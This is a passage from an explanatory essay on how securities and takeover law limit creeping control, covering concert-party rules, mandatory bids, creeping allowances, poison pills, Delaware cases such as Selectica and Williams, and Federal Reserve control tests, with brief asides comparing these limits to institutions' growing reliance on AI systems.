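Michael Boudett, Ceres's general counsel, replied that Climate Action 100+ had always acted within securities law and that each investor decides for itself how to vote. His statement appears in Mother Jones' *Trump's SEC is threatening big investors that pushed ExxonMobil on climate risk* (2026), first published by Inside Climate News. Some voting data support him. Reuters' *Investors in biggest climate pressure group don't like to pressure* (2023) found that directors at 15 companies the initiative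 considered laggards on climate had won re-election with more than 95 percent of the votes on average. If the initiative's members had voted as a disciplined bloc, they would have had a larger effect on those results. But the SEC was concerned with one planned campaign at ExxonMobil, and averages from other companies cannot show what happened there.

In the same story, shareholder advocates argue that the report was meant to intimidate investors. The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, was an Exxon attorney during the campaign, according to his LinkedIn profile, but an SEC spokesperson said he had recused himself. Jim Moloney, who heads the SEC's corporation finance division, said the report reminded investors of their responsibilities. The SEC applies its reasoning to any organisation that coordinates votes this way, whatever its cause.

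### British and European lines

British and European rules give investors more specific warnings about when they will count as one holder. Under the UK Takeover Code, people act in concert when they cooperate, under a formal or informal agreement or understanding, to obtain or consolidate control of a company or to frustrate a bid. The Code presumes that certain groups are acting in concert unless they show otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the people who know what they agreed. These groups include a company and its subsidiaries, close relatives, and a fund manager and the funds whose investments it chooses. The four funds at Example Co would not be presumed to act in concert just because they had voted the same way, but they normally would be if they jointly demanded a shareholders' meeting to replace the board with candidates tied to them.

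The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, took the opposite approach in 2013 by publishing a list of activities that do not by themselves make shareholders concert parties. Shareholders can discuss what to raise with a board, make joint representations to it, and agree to vote the same way on matters such as pay, dividends or environmental policy. The list does not protect cooperation on appointing directors, which regulators judge case by case. They consider, for instance, how many seats the shareholders want and whether winning them would shift the balance of power on the board. The list also does not protect investors who use a listed activity as cover for a plan to take control.

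At ExxonMobil, the European list would probably have covered an agreement to support the emissions proposal, but not one to support the "board refresh". That boundary is sensible, because whoever can choose a company's directors usually controls it. The SEC's staff instead looks at whether investors exerted pressure, so a fund can risk losing its short-form status by pressing a company on executive pay, even if it doesn't want to change who runs the company.

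The comparison is imperfect because the consequences differ. In Britain and the EU, concert parties with a large enough combined stake may have to offer to buy the whole company, so investors badly need to know in advance what they can safely do together. An American group mainly has to file a longer report, though this can be burdensome for a fund manager with holdings in thousands of companies. If the manager loses the right to file the short form just before a contested election, the cooling-off period may stop it from voting.

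### Wide tests and narrow ones

People who favour a narrow test for groups fear that a wide one silences ordinary shareholders. Scattered investors must be able to compare notes to hold managers to account, and a fund may decide not to talk to other investors if doing so risks a lawsuit. The retreat after February 2025 is the clearest evidence, although it was temporary. More than 70 investors had also left Climate Action 100+ by December 2024, according to a congressional report described by ESG Dive. They left while Republicans in Congress were investigating the initiative under antitrust law, so the ownership rules alone cannot explain their departure.

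The argument for a wide test is that investors can easily escape a narrow one. If only explicit agreements count, the four funds at Example Co can coordinate without one by signalling their intentions through an adviser, a membership organisation or the share price. The public will see four unrelated holders until the votes come in. TCI and 3G kept their board seats even after a judge found that they had hidden their cooperation for ten months.

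A wider definition does not help with wolf packs that form without communication, because an investigator has nothing to prove. A lower reporting threshold would help a little. At 3 percent, all four funds would have to report, and other shareholders could see that four activists held 16 percent, even without knowing whether they had agreed on anything. In the pack with six followers holding 2 percent each, still only the leader would have to report.

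## Mandatory bids and limits on creeping purchases

Disclosure rules let shareholders see that somebody is collecting votes, but they don't stop the buyer from collecting more. Most large economies outside the United States also require anyone who passes a set stake to offer to buy everyone else's shares, which is called a mandatory bid.

### Britain's Rule 9

Rule 9 of the UK Takeover Code requires a buyer to make an offer when a purchase takes its stake to 30 percent or more of the votes (Takeover Panel, 2023). A holder who already has between 30 and 50 percent must make one after buying even a single additional share. The stakes of people acting in concert count together. Options and swaps also count, so an investor with 20 percent in shares and 10 percent in cash-settled swaps has reached the 30 percent threshold.

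The offer must be in cash, or include a cash alternative, at no less than the highest price the buyer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose Example Co were British, and the buyer held 29.9 million of its 100 million shares. The market price is $108, but the buyer paid $115 for a large block within the previous 12 months. If it buys another 100,000 shares, it must offer $115 for each of the remaining 70 million, a total of $8.05 billion. Its first 30 million shares cost little more than $3 billion. The highest-price rule prevents the buyer from paying a few large holders a high price and then offering everyone else less.

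The buyer can make the offer conditional only on acceptances taking its stake above 50 percent of the votes. If too few shareholders accept, the offer lapses and the buyer keeps the stake it had, but the ban on further purchases still applies. A holder with more than 50 percent can buy freely, since it already controls the company.

The Panel can waive the obligation, and normally does so when a company issues new shares to an investor and the independent shareholders approve in a vote. It can also make exceptions for rescues of companies in serious financial trouble, and for lenders who seize shares held as security and soon sell enough of them. If the Panel lets a buyer sell down below 30 percent instead of bidding, it can cap the buyer's votes below that level until the sale is complete.

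A holder's percentage can also rise without the holder buying any shares. If an investor has 28 million shares of Example Co and the company buys back 8 million from other shareholders, the investor's stake grows to 28/92, or 30.4 percent. The Takeover Panel's *Dual Class Share Structures, IPOs and Share Buybacks* (2025) gives an example of a larger increase. A founder has six shares with ten votes each, and other people have 40 shares with one vote each. One of them owns 15 shares, which carry 15 of the 100 votes. When the founder's shares convert to ordinary shares, perhaps because the founder retires, the total falls to 46 votes and the same 15 shares carry about 33 percent.

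Under amendments in force since February 2026, the Code treats both kinds of increase as acquisitions, but the Panel normally excuses an "innocent bystander" who had no reason to expect the change. Directors get less leniency over buybacks, because they can influence whether one happens. They need the independent shareholders' approval first. (An AI system's share of an institution's decisions could rise in the same way, if the institution cut the staff who made the others.)

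The rule came out of arguments in the City of London about buyers who gained control through private deals and market purchases, paid a premium to a few holders and offered the rest nothing. The Code first required such buyers to make a general offer in 1972, once they reached 40 percent, and lowered the threshold to 30 percent in 1974. Supporters argue that all shareholders should share the premium for a controlling block because it buys power over everyone's investment. Opponents reply that the owner of a large block has often spent years supervising the managers and deserves a reward for it. They also point out that buyers who must be ready to pay for the whole company will attempt fewer takeovers, including useful ones.

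The 30 percent line is open to dispute because a buyer who stops at 29.9 percent will often have working control already, yet the other shareholders get no offer.

### The European directive

*Directive 2004/25/EC* (2004) made the mandatory bid rule apply across the European Union. Under Article 5, a person who gains control of a listed company, alone or with others acting in concert, must offer to buy all the remaining voting shares at an "equitable price". This is normally the highest price the buyer paid during a period of six to 12 months, as set by each member state. A 1989 draft would have capped the threshold for a bid at a third of the votes. The final version lets each member state set the threshold and doesn't limit further purchases by someone who has already passed it.

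| Country | Trigger (at or just above) | What a holder between the trigger and 50% can add |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 30% | 0.05 points in 12 months |
| France | 30% | 1 point in 12 months |
| Germany | 30% | Any amount, once it has made a bid |
| Finland | 30%, and again at 50% | Any amount, but passing 50% requires another bid |
| Poland | 50% | Not applicable |

These differences matter a great deal to small shareholders. A buyer with 45 percent of a Polish company would win almost any election without having to offer to buy the other shareholders' shares. In Ireland, a holder with 30 percent can buy hardly any more shares without having to make that offer.

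### How long creeping takes

A creeping allowance is the stake a holder may add in a given period without making a bid. Suppose a holder starts with *s* percent, may add up to *a* points in each period of *t* years, and buys the maximum immediately and then every *t* years. It gains a majority with the *n*th purchase, where *n* is the smallest whole number for which *s* + *na* is more than 50. Because the first purchase is immediate, reaching a majority takes (*n* − 1)*t* years.

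In Australia, a holder with 20 percent can add 3 percentage points every six months. The tenth purchase brings it to exactly 50 percent, and the eleventh, five years after the first, gives it a majority. The table also shows when each holder would pass 37.5 percent, which is half the votes cast at 75 percent turnout.

| Place | Start | Allowance | Passes 37.5% after | Passes 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
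| Australia | 20% | 3 points in 6 months | 2½ years | 5 years |
| India | 25% | 5 points a year | 2 years | 5 years |
| Hong Kong | 30% | 2 points a year | 3 years | 10 years |
| France | 30% | 1 point a year | 7 years | 20 years |

If turnout stays at 75 percent, the holder can outvote everyone else combined in at most half the time it needs to reach a majority stake. In 2014, France halved its annual allowance from 2 percentage points to 1, which doubled the time to a majority from 10 years to 20.

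India measures its allowance by financial year, so a holder can move faster than the table suggests. A holder that buys 5 points on 31 March and another 5 on 1 April goes from 25 to 35 percent in two days, and can pass 50 percent after about four years.

Australia's creeping allowance is the most useful to outsiders. In Hong Kong, as Baker McKenzie's *Effecting a Takeover* explains, a buyer must make a general offer on reaching 30 percent, so the allowance mainly helps holders already lawfully above that level, such as founders. India and France also require an offer at the point where their allowances begin. Australian law prohibits purchases that take a holder above 20 percent unless an exception applies. The exceptions include a takeover bid and shareholder approval, according to the Takeovers Panel's *Summary of takeover provisions*. The creeping allowance is another, and Allens' *Exceptions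 to the 20% rule* describes it as open to anyone whose stake has been above 19 percent for the previous six months. An outsider can therefore buy 20 percent on the exchange, wait six months, and then use the allowance to reach a majority without making an offer.

At Example Co, going from 20 percent to just over 50 this way would cost about $3 billion at a steady share price of $100, in instalments of no more than $300 million. The owners of the other half of the company would never receive an offer. The slow pace gives other shareholders time to notice and sell, but only at the market price. The Australian government once considered abolishing the exception on the ground that it conflicts with the purpose of the country's takeover law, which is to have control change hands in an efficient, competitive and informed market. The exception has survived, and *RG 6* (2026), guidance from the Australian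 securities regulator ASIC, still has a section on it.

All these limits depend on someone adding up the right stakes. On 18 May 2016, Best Sincere bought a million shares in the Hong Kong clothing retailer Giordano. Hong Kong's regulator later found that Best Sincere was acting in concert with the Chow Tai Fook group and that this small purchase had taken their combined stake past 30 percent. Charltons' *Hong Kong Takeovers Code Update* reports that they should have offered HK$3.60 a share, the highest price any of them had paid in the previous six months. The same findings covered events in September 2022, so shareholders waited more than six years to learn that they had missed an offer.

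### ACS and Hochtief

In 2010 the Spanish builder ACS owned 29.9 percent of Hochtief, Germany's largest construction company. Under German law, buying enough shares to reach 30 percent would have forced it to bid for all the rest. But a shareholder who reaches 30 percent through a voluntary offer to all the others doesn't have to make a mandatory bid, and can then buy as many shares as it likes on the exchange. ACS therefore needed an offer that only a few shareholders would accept.

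In September ACS proposed to swap eight of its own shares for every five in Hochtief. The offer valued the 70 percent ACS didn't own at €2.76 billion, but it said openly it wanted only slightly more than half the company, according to KHL's *German regulator allows ACS offer for Hochtief*. Many Germans were outraged. OSW (2010), a Polish research institute, describes a widespread suspicion that ACS wanted to buy Hochtief cheaply and break it up, perhaps to get its Asian business.

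Hochtief called the offer too low. On 6 December it agreed to issue new shares to Qatar's state holding company, which took a 9.1 percent stake for about €400 million. If that was 9.1 percent of the enlarged company, the share issue cut ACS's stake to about 27.2 percent. ACS then raised its offer to nine shares for five, which the regulator BaFin allowed. BaFin also considered whether Southeastern, another investor, had acted in concert with ACS, because any price Southeastern had paid for Hochtief shares would then have counted towards the minimum offer price.

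Even the higher offer was worth slightly less than Hochtief's market price. On the morning of 4 January 2011, ACS's shares traded at €35.10 and Hochtief's at €63.51, according to The Local's *Spain's ACS grabs crucial Hochtief stake* (2011). At nine ACS shares for every five Hochtief shares, the offer was worth €63.17 per Hochtief share. At the original ratio, it would have been worth €56.15.

It was enough for ACS, which announced that day that it had 30.34 percent. When the offer closed, it had 33.5 percent, and KHL's *ACS confirms Hochtief stronghold* (2011) reports that it gained just 3.6 percent of the company through the offer. ACS kept buying in the market and had 50.2 percent by June, according to KHL's *ACS secures majority stake in Hochtief* (2011). It had gained a majority in less than nine months without paying the other shareholders a premium for control.

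British law also exempts a bidder who gains control through a voluntary offer from making a mandatory bid, but the same plan would have failed there. Under the Takeover Code, a voluntary offer normally succeeds only if it takes the bidder above 50 percent of the votes. An offer that ended at 33.5 percent would have lapsed, and ACS would have had to return the shares. France introduced a similar requirement in 2014. The German exemption is based on the idea that a voluntary offer has already given every shareholder a chance to leave, but an offer at or below the market price gives them nothing they didn't have before.

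### When the rule stops a sale

Bebchuk (1994) compares two ways of treating the sale of a controlling block. Under the "market rule", which the United States follows, the owner can sell the block alone and keep the whole premium. Under the "equal opportunity rule", the buyer must offer every shareholder the same terms, as in a mandatory bid. Bebchuk finds that the market rule lets through more useful sales, but also more harmful ones.

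Suppose one investor owns 30 percent of Example Co, and the block is worth only the value of its shares to that investor, $3 billion. A dishonest buyer would run the company badly, reducing the value of each share to $90, and would divert $0.8 billion to itself through deals with its other businesses. The block is therefore worth 30 million × $90 plus $0.8 billion, or $3.5 billion, to the buyer. Both sides would gain from a sale at any price between $3 billion and $3.5 billion, but the other shareholders would lose $700 million. If the buyer had to offer every shareholder at least $100 a share, it would pay $10 billion for a company worth $9.8 billion to it, so it would not buy.

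In another version, the existing owner of the 30 percent block exploits the company, taking $1 billion of private benefits, and won't sell the block for less than $4 billion, or $133.33 a share. A more capable buyer would raise the shares to $110 and take only $0.8 billion, which makes the block worth $4.1 billion to the buyer. A sale of the block alone would benefit both of them and add $700 million to the value of the other shareholders' shares. Under the equal opportunity rule, the buyer would have to offer $133.33 for all 100 million shares, or $13.3 billion in total. The company is worth only $11.8 billion to the buyer, so the sale doesn't happen and the worse controller stays.

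| | Harmful buyer | Useful buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Block's value to the seller | $3.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Block's value to the buyer | $3.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Least the buyer must offer for the whole company | $10.0 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Whole company's value to the buyer | $9.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Change in total value if the sale happens | −$0.2 billion | +$0.8 billion |

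To put this generally, let *V* be the value of all the shares, *B* the controller's private benefits and *α* the size of the block, with 0 for the seller and 1 for the buyer. A sale increases total value if

*V*₁ + *B*₁ > *V*₀ + *B*₀.

The market rule lets it through if *αV*₁ + *B*₁ > *αV*₀ + *B*₀, which gives too little weight to what happens to the other shareholders. The equal opportunity rule requires

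*V*₁ + *B*₁ > *V*₀ + *B*₀/*α*.

If the seller holds a 30 percent block, the mandatory bid rule makes the buyer pay 3.3 times the seller's private benefits, because the buyer must compensate every shareholder as if they had enjoyed those benefits too. If the seller has no private benefits, the rule allows all sales that increase total value and prevents the rest.

Whether the market rule or the mandatory bid works better overall depends on who buys and sells control. Bebchuk shows that the market rule is superior if ability and appetite for private gain follow the same distributions among new controllers as among old ones. The mandatory bid has less harm to prevent where courts already stop controllers from diverting much money. Harmful buyers have little to gain there, so the mandatory bid mostly hinders useful ones.

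The model describes the sale of an existing block, but a creeping buyer acquires shares from scattered holders. These holders have no private benefits to lose, so *B*₀ is zero and the rule doesn't price out a useful buyer as in the second example. (The managers may lose comfortable jobs, but the buyer doesn't have to compensate them through the share price.) The remaining objection is that someone who would run Example Co better may be able to raise $3 billion for a 30 percent stake but not another $7 billion for the rest.

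### What the United States has instead

American law doesn't require a shareholder who passes a certain stake to offer to buy the remaining shares. In the Williams Act, Congress stayed neutral about takeovers and left the rights attached to shares to the states. Federal rules require a bidder to treat all shareholders equally once it has begun a tender offer, but the bidder decides whether to begin one. In 1983 an SEC advisory committee recommended that nobody be allowed to pass 20 percent except through a tender offer or by buying new shares from the company, but Congress didn't adopt the proposal.

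State courts had already declined to create such a rule. In *Zetlin v. Hanson Holdings* (1979), a small shareholder of Gable Industries complained that the owners of a 44.4 percent block had sold it for $15 a share when the market price was $7.38. New York's highest court held that they could keep the premium, provided they weren't selling to a looter or otherwise acting in bad faith. It reasoned that if sellers had to share the premium, control could in practice be transferred only through an offer to all shareholders, and that only the legislature should make such a radical change.

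State legislatures did act in the late 1980s, mostly to protect local companies. An Indiana statute took away a large new stake's votes unless the disinterested shareholders agreed to restore them, and in April 1987 the Supreme Court upheld it in *CTS v. Dynamics*. Two days later, North Carolina passed a law that required an outside bidder to get the consent of 95 percent of shareholders for a merger unless the bidder paid a fair price. Minnesota passed its own law at the request of the retailer Dayton-Hudson, then a takeover target. So many states were considering statutes like Indiana's that a committee of state regulators and lawyers drafted NASAA's *Model State Control Share Act* (1988) for them to copy.

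Unlike a mandatory bid rule, a control-share law of this kind doesn't require an offer to the other shareholders, but it lets them decide whether the buyer can vote its newest shares. If Example Co were in a state whose law had a 20 percent trigger, its buyer could own 30 percent of the shares without being able to vote all of them.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter I, Title 8, Delaware Code*, which the governor signed in February 1988, instead bars a company from merging with a new shareholder for three years after that shareholder acquires 15 percent of its stock. The bar doesn't apply if the board approved before the shareholder passed 15 percent, or if the purchase that took the shareholder past that level brought its holding to at least 85 percent. The Middle Market's *From the hustings the roll of states with takeover control laws* lists 30 states with laws of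 this type. These laws are aimed at buyers who borrow heavily and need the target's assets to repay the debt.

Other statutes set a minimum price for a merger that follows a takeover. The American laws most similar to Rule 9 are in Maine, Pennsylvania and South Dakota. In those states, a buyer who passes a set share of the votes must notify the other shareholders, who can then demand that the buyer purchase their shares, according to Baker McKenzie (2025).

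The Delaware statute does little to restrain Example Co's buyer. The buyer can still vote all of its 30 million shares, replace the directors and change the company's strategy, as long as it doesn't want a merger or a similar deal with the company. If it does, it can stop buying at 14.9 percent, win a proxy contest and have the new board approve the deal, a route The Middle Market also describes.

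## Poison pills as tripwires

American boards can stop a creeping buyer themselves by adopting a poison pill, formally called a shareholder rights plan. They can adopt one in a day without a shareholder vote.

### How a pill works

1. The board gives shareholders one right for each share they own. The rights have almost no value until somebody reaches the trigger, which is often 15 percent.
2. A buyer reaches the trigger. Its own rights become void, but everyone else's remain valid.
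3. The board has a short time, often ten business days, to excuse the buyer or to exchange the other holders' rights for new shares.
4. If it does neither, the other holders can use their rights to buy new shares at half price. Lawyers call this a "flip-in".

Suppose a buyer reaches 15 percent of Example Co, and every share the buyer doesn't own carries a right to buy $800 of stock for $400. At $100 a share, each right buys eight new shares. If the holders of the other 85 million shares all use their rights, they pay $34 billion for 680 million new shares. The company is then worth $44 billion, divided among 780 million shares. In an exchange, the other holders instead receive one free share for each right.

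| | Before | Flip-in | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 100 million | 780 million | 185 million |
| Value of each share | $100 | $56.41 | $54.05 |
| Buyer's percentage | 15% | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| Value of buyer's stake | $1.5 billion | $846 million | $811 million |

In general, if the buyer holds a fraction *a* of the company and each other share brings *k* new ones, the buyer's fraction falls to

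*a* / (1 + *k*(1 − *a*)).

In the flip-in, the other shareholders gain the $654 million that the buyer loses, or about $7.70 for each share they already had. But a person with 100 shares would have to pay $40,000 to exercise their rights, and anyone who let the rights lapse would be diluted as much as the buyer. An exchange avoids this problem because the other shareholders pay nothing.

Few buyers will accept such a loss, so in practice the pill caps a buyer's stake. Example Co's buyer must report its stake when it passes 5 percent, about eight months before it would reach 15 percent at its usual pace, so the board has time to adopt a pill. If the buyer stops at 14.9 percent and turnout is 75 percent, it needs 37.6 percent of the other votes cast to win a board election, compared with 16.7 percent if it held 30 percent. It can still nominate candidates, and if they win a majority of the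 seats, they can cancel the pill. In 1998 Delaware's Supreme Court struck down a pill that would have barred newly elected directors, for six months, from cancelling it to benefit a bidder who had backed them.

The earliest pills didn't stop creeping purchases. They had only a "flip-over", which let shareholders buy the acquirer's stock at half price if the acquirer merged with their company. In 1985 the financier James Goldsmith got around one at the paper company Crown Zellerbach by buying a majority of the shares without merging the companies. Companies then added the flip-in, which takes effect without a merger.

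### What the courts ask of directors

Household International adopted one of these early pills, with triggers of 20 and 30 percent, to deter a possible bid by a firm linked to one of its directors. The SEC filed a brief supporting the shareholders who challenged it, according to the opinion in vLex's *Moran v. Household International, Inc*, but Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the plan in November 1985. Two days later, Wachtell Lipton, the law firm that had devised the pill, quoted the court's reasoning to clients in *Share Purchase Rights Plans* (1985). The court thought that planning ahead might make managers less likely to use poor judgement under the pressure of a bid.

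The court did not decide how long a board could keep its pill once a real bidder appeared. Wolfe, Shannon and Ashman explain in *Practical Lessons to Be Learned Concerning Poison Pills* that directors would face closer scrutiny at that point, but that lawyers argued for the next 25 years about what that scrutiny required.

That scrutiny is the *Unocal* test, named after another 1985 Delaware case. Courts normally defer to directors' business decisions, but here the directors must justify themselves in two steps. First, they must show that they investigated in good faith and had reasonable grounds to see a threat to the company. Second, they must show that their response was proportionate. A response fails automatically if it forces the board's preferred alternative on shareholders or makes a successful proxy contest "realistically unattainable". Otherwise, it must fall within a range of reasonable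 responses.

Selectica, a software company, had never made an annual profit. In March 2009 it was worth roughly $23 million but had about $160 million of past losses that could reduce future tax bills. Under American tax law, a company loses much of this benefit if more than half its ownership changes within three years, counting only holders of 5 percent or more. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion in *Versata Enterprises, Inc. v. Selectica, Inc* (Holland, 2010), a competitor, Trilogy, bought more than 5 percent of the company in late 2008. Selectica's adviser put the change in ownership at about 40 percent, and the board responded by cutting the pill's trigger from 15 percent to 4.99 percent.

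Trilogy deliberately bought past the limit in December, taking its stake to 6.7 percent. One of its executives said this would add "clarity and urgency" to talks about the two companies' other disputes. Selectica offered three times to excuse Trilogy if it stopped buying. Trilogy refused, and its demands included a $5 million payment and a buyback of its shares. The board then exchanged the other shareholders' rights for shares, which cut Trilogy's stake to about 3.3 percent and froze trading in the stock for a month. Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Low-Threshold Poison Pill to Protect NOLs* describes this as the first time a company had used a pill to dilute an acquirer.

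The flip-in would have been far harsher. Each right would have bought $36 of stock for $18, or about 52 shares at 69 cents each. If all the other shareholders had used their rights, Trilogy would have kept about 0.1 percent of the company.

The court upheld the pill. The directors had relied on expert advice and had taken the 4.99 percent trigger from tax law rather than choosing it to suit themselves. Trilogy argued that nobody could win a proxy contest with so small a stake. But an expert for Selectica had found 15 contests at very small companies in which the challenger held less than 5.49 percent, and the challengers won seats in ten of them. That sample is small and probably overstates a challenger's chances, since people tend to start contests they expect to win. Selectica was also unusually easy to campaign in, because seven investors held most of its stock. Bayard (2010) points out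 that the court didn't approve 4.99 percent triggers in general.

Trilogy also objected that Selectica had a staggered board, so a challenger would have to win two elections to take control and cancel the pill. The court replied that a delay does not make victory unattainable.

Air Products spent a year trying to buy Airgas, a rival supplier of industrial gases, and finally offered $70 a share. Airgas shareholders could not accept while the board kept its pill in place. The offer was all cash and fully financed, and shareholders had heard the board's objections, according to Potter Anderson's *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*. In February 2011 Chancellor William Chandler still let the pill stand. He concluded in his opinion, published by FindLaw, that the power to defeat an inadequate offer "ultimately lies with the board of directors". He accepted that the offer was a threat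 because most shareholders would probably sell for too little.

That comes close to letting directors overrule shareholders because they disagree about the price. Morgan Lewis' *The End of Shotgun Weddings in Delaware* (2011) notes that Chandler felt constrained by earlier Supreme Court decisions. He did ask for evidence of good faith. Hamilton (2011) emphasises that the board was independent and relied on three outside financial advisers, and that Chandler said he wasn't endorsing a policy of "just say never". Three directors whom Air Products had got elected also came to think $70 was too low.

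In late 2015, the French company Air Liquide agreed to buy Airgas for $143 a share. Supporters of pills often cite this as proof that the board was right. But American share prices had risen by about half in the meantime, so shareholders who sold at $70 and invested elsewhere could have made some of the same gain.

**Third Point.** The auction house Sotheby's adopted a poison pill with two triggers in 2013. Passive investors who filed the short Schedule 13G could hold up to 20 percent of the shares, but activists could hold only 10 percent. At 75 percent turnout, a 10 percent holder needs 42.3 percent of the other votes to win an election, while a 20 percent holder needs 31.8 percent. The lower trigger therefore disadvantaged the shareholders most likely to challenge the directors.

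Dan Loeb's hedge fund Third Point, which held just under 10 percent of Sotheby's, sought three of the twelve board seats and asked the company to let it buy more shares. Sotheby's refused, and the court declined to intervene before the election. It found that the board was entitled to guard against "creeping control" because several hedge funds were buying shares at once. That danger had passed by the time Loeb asked to buy more, but the court accepted a different reason for refusing him, that he might gain an informal veto as the largest shareholder. Sotheby's settled before the vote and gave Third Point its three seats.

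### The pill that went too far

In March 2020 the pipeline company Williams adopted a pill with a 5 percent trigger. The pandemic and an oil price war had cut its share price by about 55 percent since January. *The Williams Companies Stockholder Litigation* (McCormick, 2021), the judgment that struck the pill down, gives an unusually full account of how a board decides to adopt one.

The idea came from Charles Cogut, a director and retired takeover lawyer. He testified that he wanted to "insulate" management from activists, and he called pills "the nuclear weapon of corporate governance". He expected support from the chief executive, who had "barely survived" an attempt by activist directors to remove him in 2016. The company's general counsel advised holding two board meetings because that would look better. The directors made the decision at the first meeting, before they had a draft of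 the plan, and the second lasted 40 minutes. Most of them later admitted they hadn't read the plan's key features before the lawsuit.

One of these features was a clause on acting in concert that went well beyond the federal definition of a group. The board could add two investors' stakes together, even without any agreement between them, if each knew what the other was doing, both pursued a common goal related to influencing control, and there was one further sign of coordination, such as attending the same meetings. If investor A acted in concert with B, and B with C, the plan also counted A and C together, even if neither had heard of the other.

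The exemption for passive investors was also too narrow, apparently because someone wrote "and" where the board meant "or". On the day the company announced the pill, BlackRock, its largest shareholder, e-mailed to say that the pill didn't look good. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Chancery Court Strikes 5% Poison Pill With "Extreme" Features* (2021), an e-mail criticising the pill would have been enough for BlackRock to lose its exemption.

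The judge, Kathaleen McCormick, considered three threats that the directors had identified:

- Activism in general was not a threat the board could act on, because Delaware directors cannot justify a defence by claiming that shareholders would vote mistakenly.
- The danger that activists would pursue short-term profits or distract management might count in some cases, but not while it was hypothetical. Williams knew of no activist who was buying its shares.
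- The danger that someone would quickly buy a large stake before having to report it was more plausible. In 2010 two investors had acquired more than a quarter of the retailer J.C. Penney before the disclosure deadline. McCormick assumed, without deciding, that a board could guard against this.

McCormick still found the response disproportionate. Her main objection was to the clause on acting in concert, which could deter investors from talking to each other before a proxy contest. The low trigger troubled her less, since 5 percent of Williams cost about $650 million, more than most activists could invest in smaller companies whose pills had higher triggers. Williams argued that its board would never use the clause against harmless conversations, but McCormick replied that boards could defend almost any pill this way.

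Her judgment also discusses milder pills. Guhan Subramanian, a Harvard professor who testified for Williams, had earlier proposed a 5 percent pill that exempts anyone who discloses their stake within two days. Coffee and Palia had discussed one that would let a buyer continue to 15 or 20 percent if it promptly reported reaching 5 percent. Both pills dilute the stake of a buyer who stays silent, so they work more like a private disclosure rule than a limit on ownership. McCormick did not decide whether they would be legal.

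### Do pills protect shareholders or directors?

The best argument for a pill is that it stops a buyer from taking control without paying the other shareholders for it. With a pill in place, Example Co's buyer must either negotiate with the board or persuade the other shareholders to elect its candidates. The board gains time to look for a better buyer or explain why the company is worth more. In countries with mandatory bids, the law provides part of this protection by requiring the buyer to make every shareholder an offer. A board, however, can waive its pill for a favoured investor without getting the other shareholders anything.

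Critics argue that directors use pills to protect their jobs. Early research gave this view modest support. Paul Malatesta and Ralph Walkling found in 1988 that share prices fell by a little under 1 percent on average when companies announced pills. But in *Poison or Placebo?* (1995), Robert Comment and William Schwert found little sign that pills prevented takeovers, and sellers with pills received higher premiums. Price reactions to these announcements are also hard to interpret, because news of a pill may lower the price by making a takeover less likely, or raise it by leading investors to infer that a bidder is nearby.

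Comparing companies with and without pills is no easier, because a company without one can adopt one quickly. If every board can do this when it needs to, shareholders in the two kinds of company face much the same obstacle. Williams, for example, had kept a draft pill "on the shelf" for years, probably with a 15 percent trigger, and adopted its new plan about a day after the board first met on it. John Coates raised this objection to the existing studies in 2000, in *Takeover Defenses in the Shadow of the Pill*.

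Some later studies still found that companies with pills were worth less. Emiliano Catan's *The Insignificance of Clear-Day Poison Pills* (2019) attributes this mostly to timing, since companies tend to adopt pills after their value has already fallen. Williams fits this pattern because it adopted its pill after the crash. The number of pills in force fell from 946 at the end of 2009 to 55 at the end of 2019, according to figures that Morgan Stanley gave the Williams board, but companies without a pill could still adopt one. These studies suggest that having a pill in place on an ordinary day matters little. They don't measure what shareholders would gain if boards could not adopt pills at all.

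During the 2020 crash, 21 companies adopted pills between 13 March and 6 April, and 13 of them were already facing activist campaigns. Ofer Eldar and Michael Wittry found in *Crisis Poison Pills* (2021) that share prices rose on average when companies announced pills during the crisis. Investors may therefore have seen some of these pills as useful protection against buyers exploiting the panic. The finding doesn't justify every pill adopted during the crash, or pills adopted in calmer markets.

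Boards still adopt pills in response to particular buyers. The broadcaster E.W. Scripps did so in November 2025, after its rival Sinclair built up a stake and offered to buy the company.

### Who controls the tripwire

Public authorities set the triggers for Schedule 13D and the mandatory bid, which apply whether or not a company's directors like the buyer. Directors set a pill's trigger, decide whether to excuse someone who crosses it, and may also decide who counts as acting in concert. They have a personal interest in each decision because the buyer may want to replace them.

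A board's conflict of interest can lead it to adopt a poison pill that treats shareholders unequally. When Ron Burkle's investment fund acquired 17.8 percent of the bookseller Barnes & Noble, the board adopted a pill with a 20 percent trigger but exempted the existing stake of about 30 percent held by the company's founder and his allies. A Delaware court upheld the pill because Burkle had disclosed that he might buy up to half the company. At Williams, the pill's clause on acting in concert exempted officers and directors acting in their official roles, so they could coordinate to keep control, while shareholders who coordinated to change it risked dilution. An institution would have a similar conflict of interest if it let the managers who rely on an AI system decide when that reliance had become excessive.

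Elections and lawsuits limit what directors can do with a pill, but both are slow. The Williams board never put its pill to a shareholder vote. At the annual meeting in April 2020, shareholders re-elected the chairman with only 67 percent support after a leading proxy adviser opposed him over the pill, but the board kept the pill. Shareholders sued that August. On 26 February 2021, McCormick ordered the board to cancel the pill, about three weeks before it would have expired.

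## Legal tests for control without a majority

A poison pill caps the votes a buyer can collect, but a shareholder below its trigger may already control the company. Regulators and courts often have to decide whether a shareholder has control, because the law gives controllers duties that other shareholders lack. For example, a company that controls an American bank must accept regular examinations and stay out of most other lines of business. Some laws define control by a fixed percentage, and others let officials weigh all the evidence. The Federal Reserve, or Fed, which supervises the owners of American banks, uses both methods.

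### The Federal Reserve's tiers

Under the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956, a company controlled a bank if it held at least 25 percent of the bank's voting shares or could choose most of its directors. Congress grew concerned that a company could direct a bank without meeting either test, so in 1970 it added a third, under which a company also has control if it "exercises a controlling influence over the management or policies" of the bank, according to the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020).

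The Fed reads those words broadly. An investor can have a controlling influence without prevailing in every decision, and the Fed cites a court decision that "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank" is enough. For decades, investors had to work out from past decisions and policy statements which deals would count as control. Since April 2020, a rule has listed the combinations of votes and other ties that lead the Fed to presume control. The table follows *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021) in the Code of Federal Regulations.

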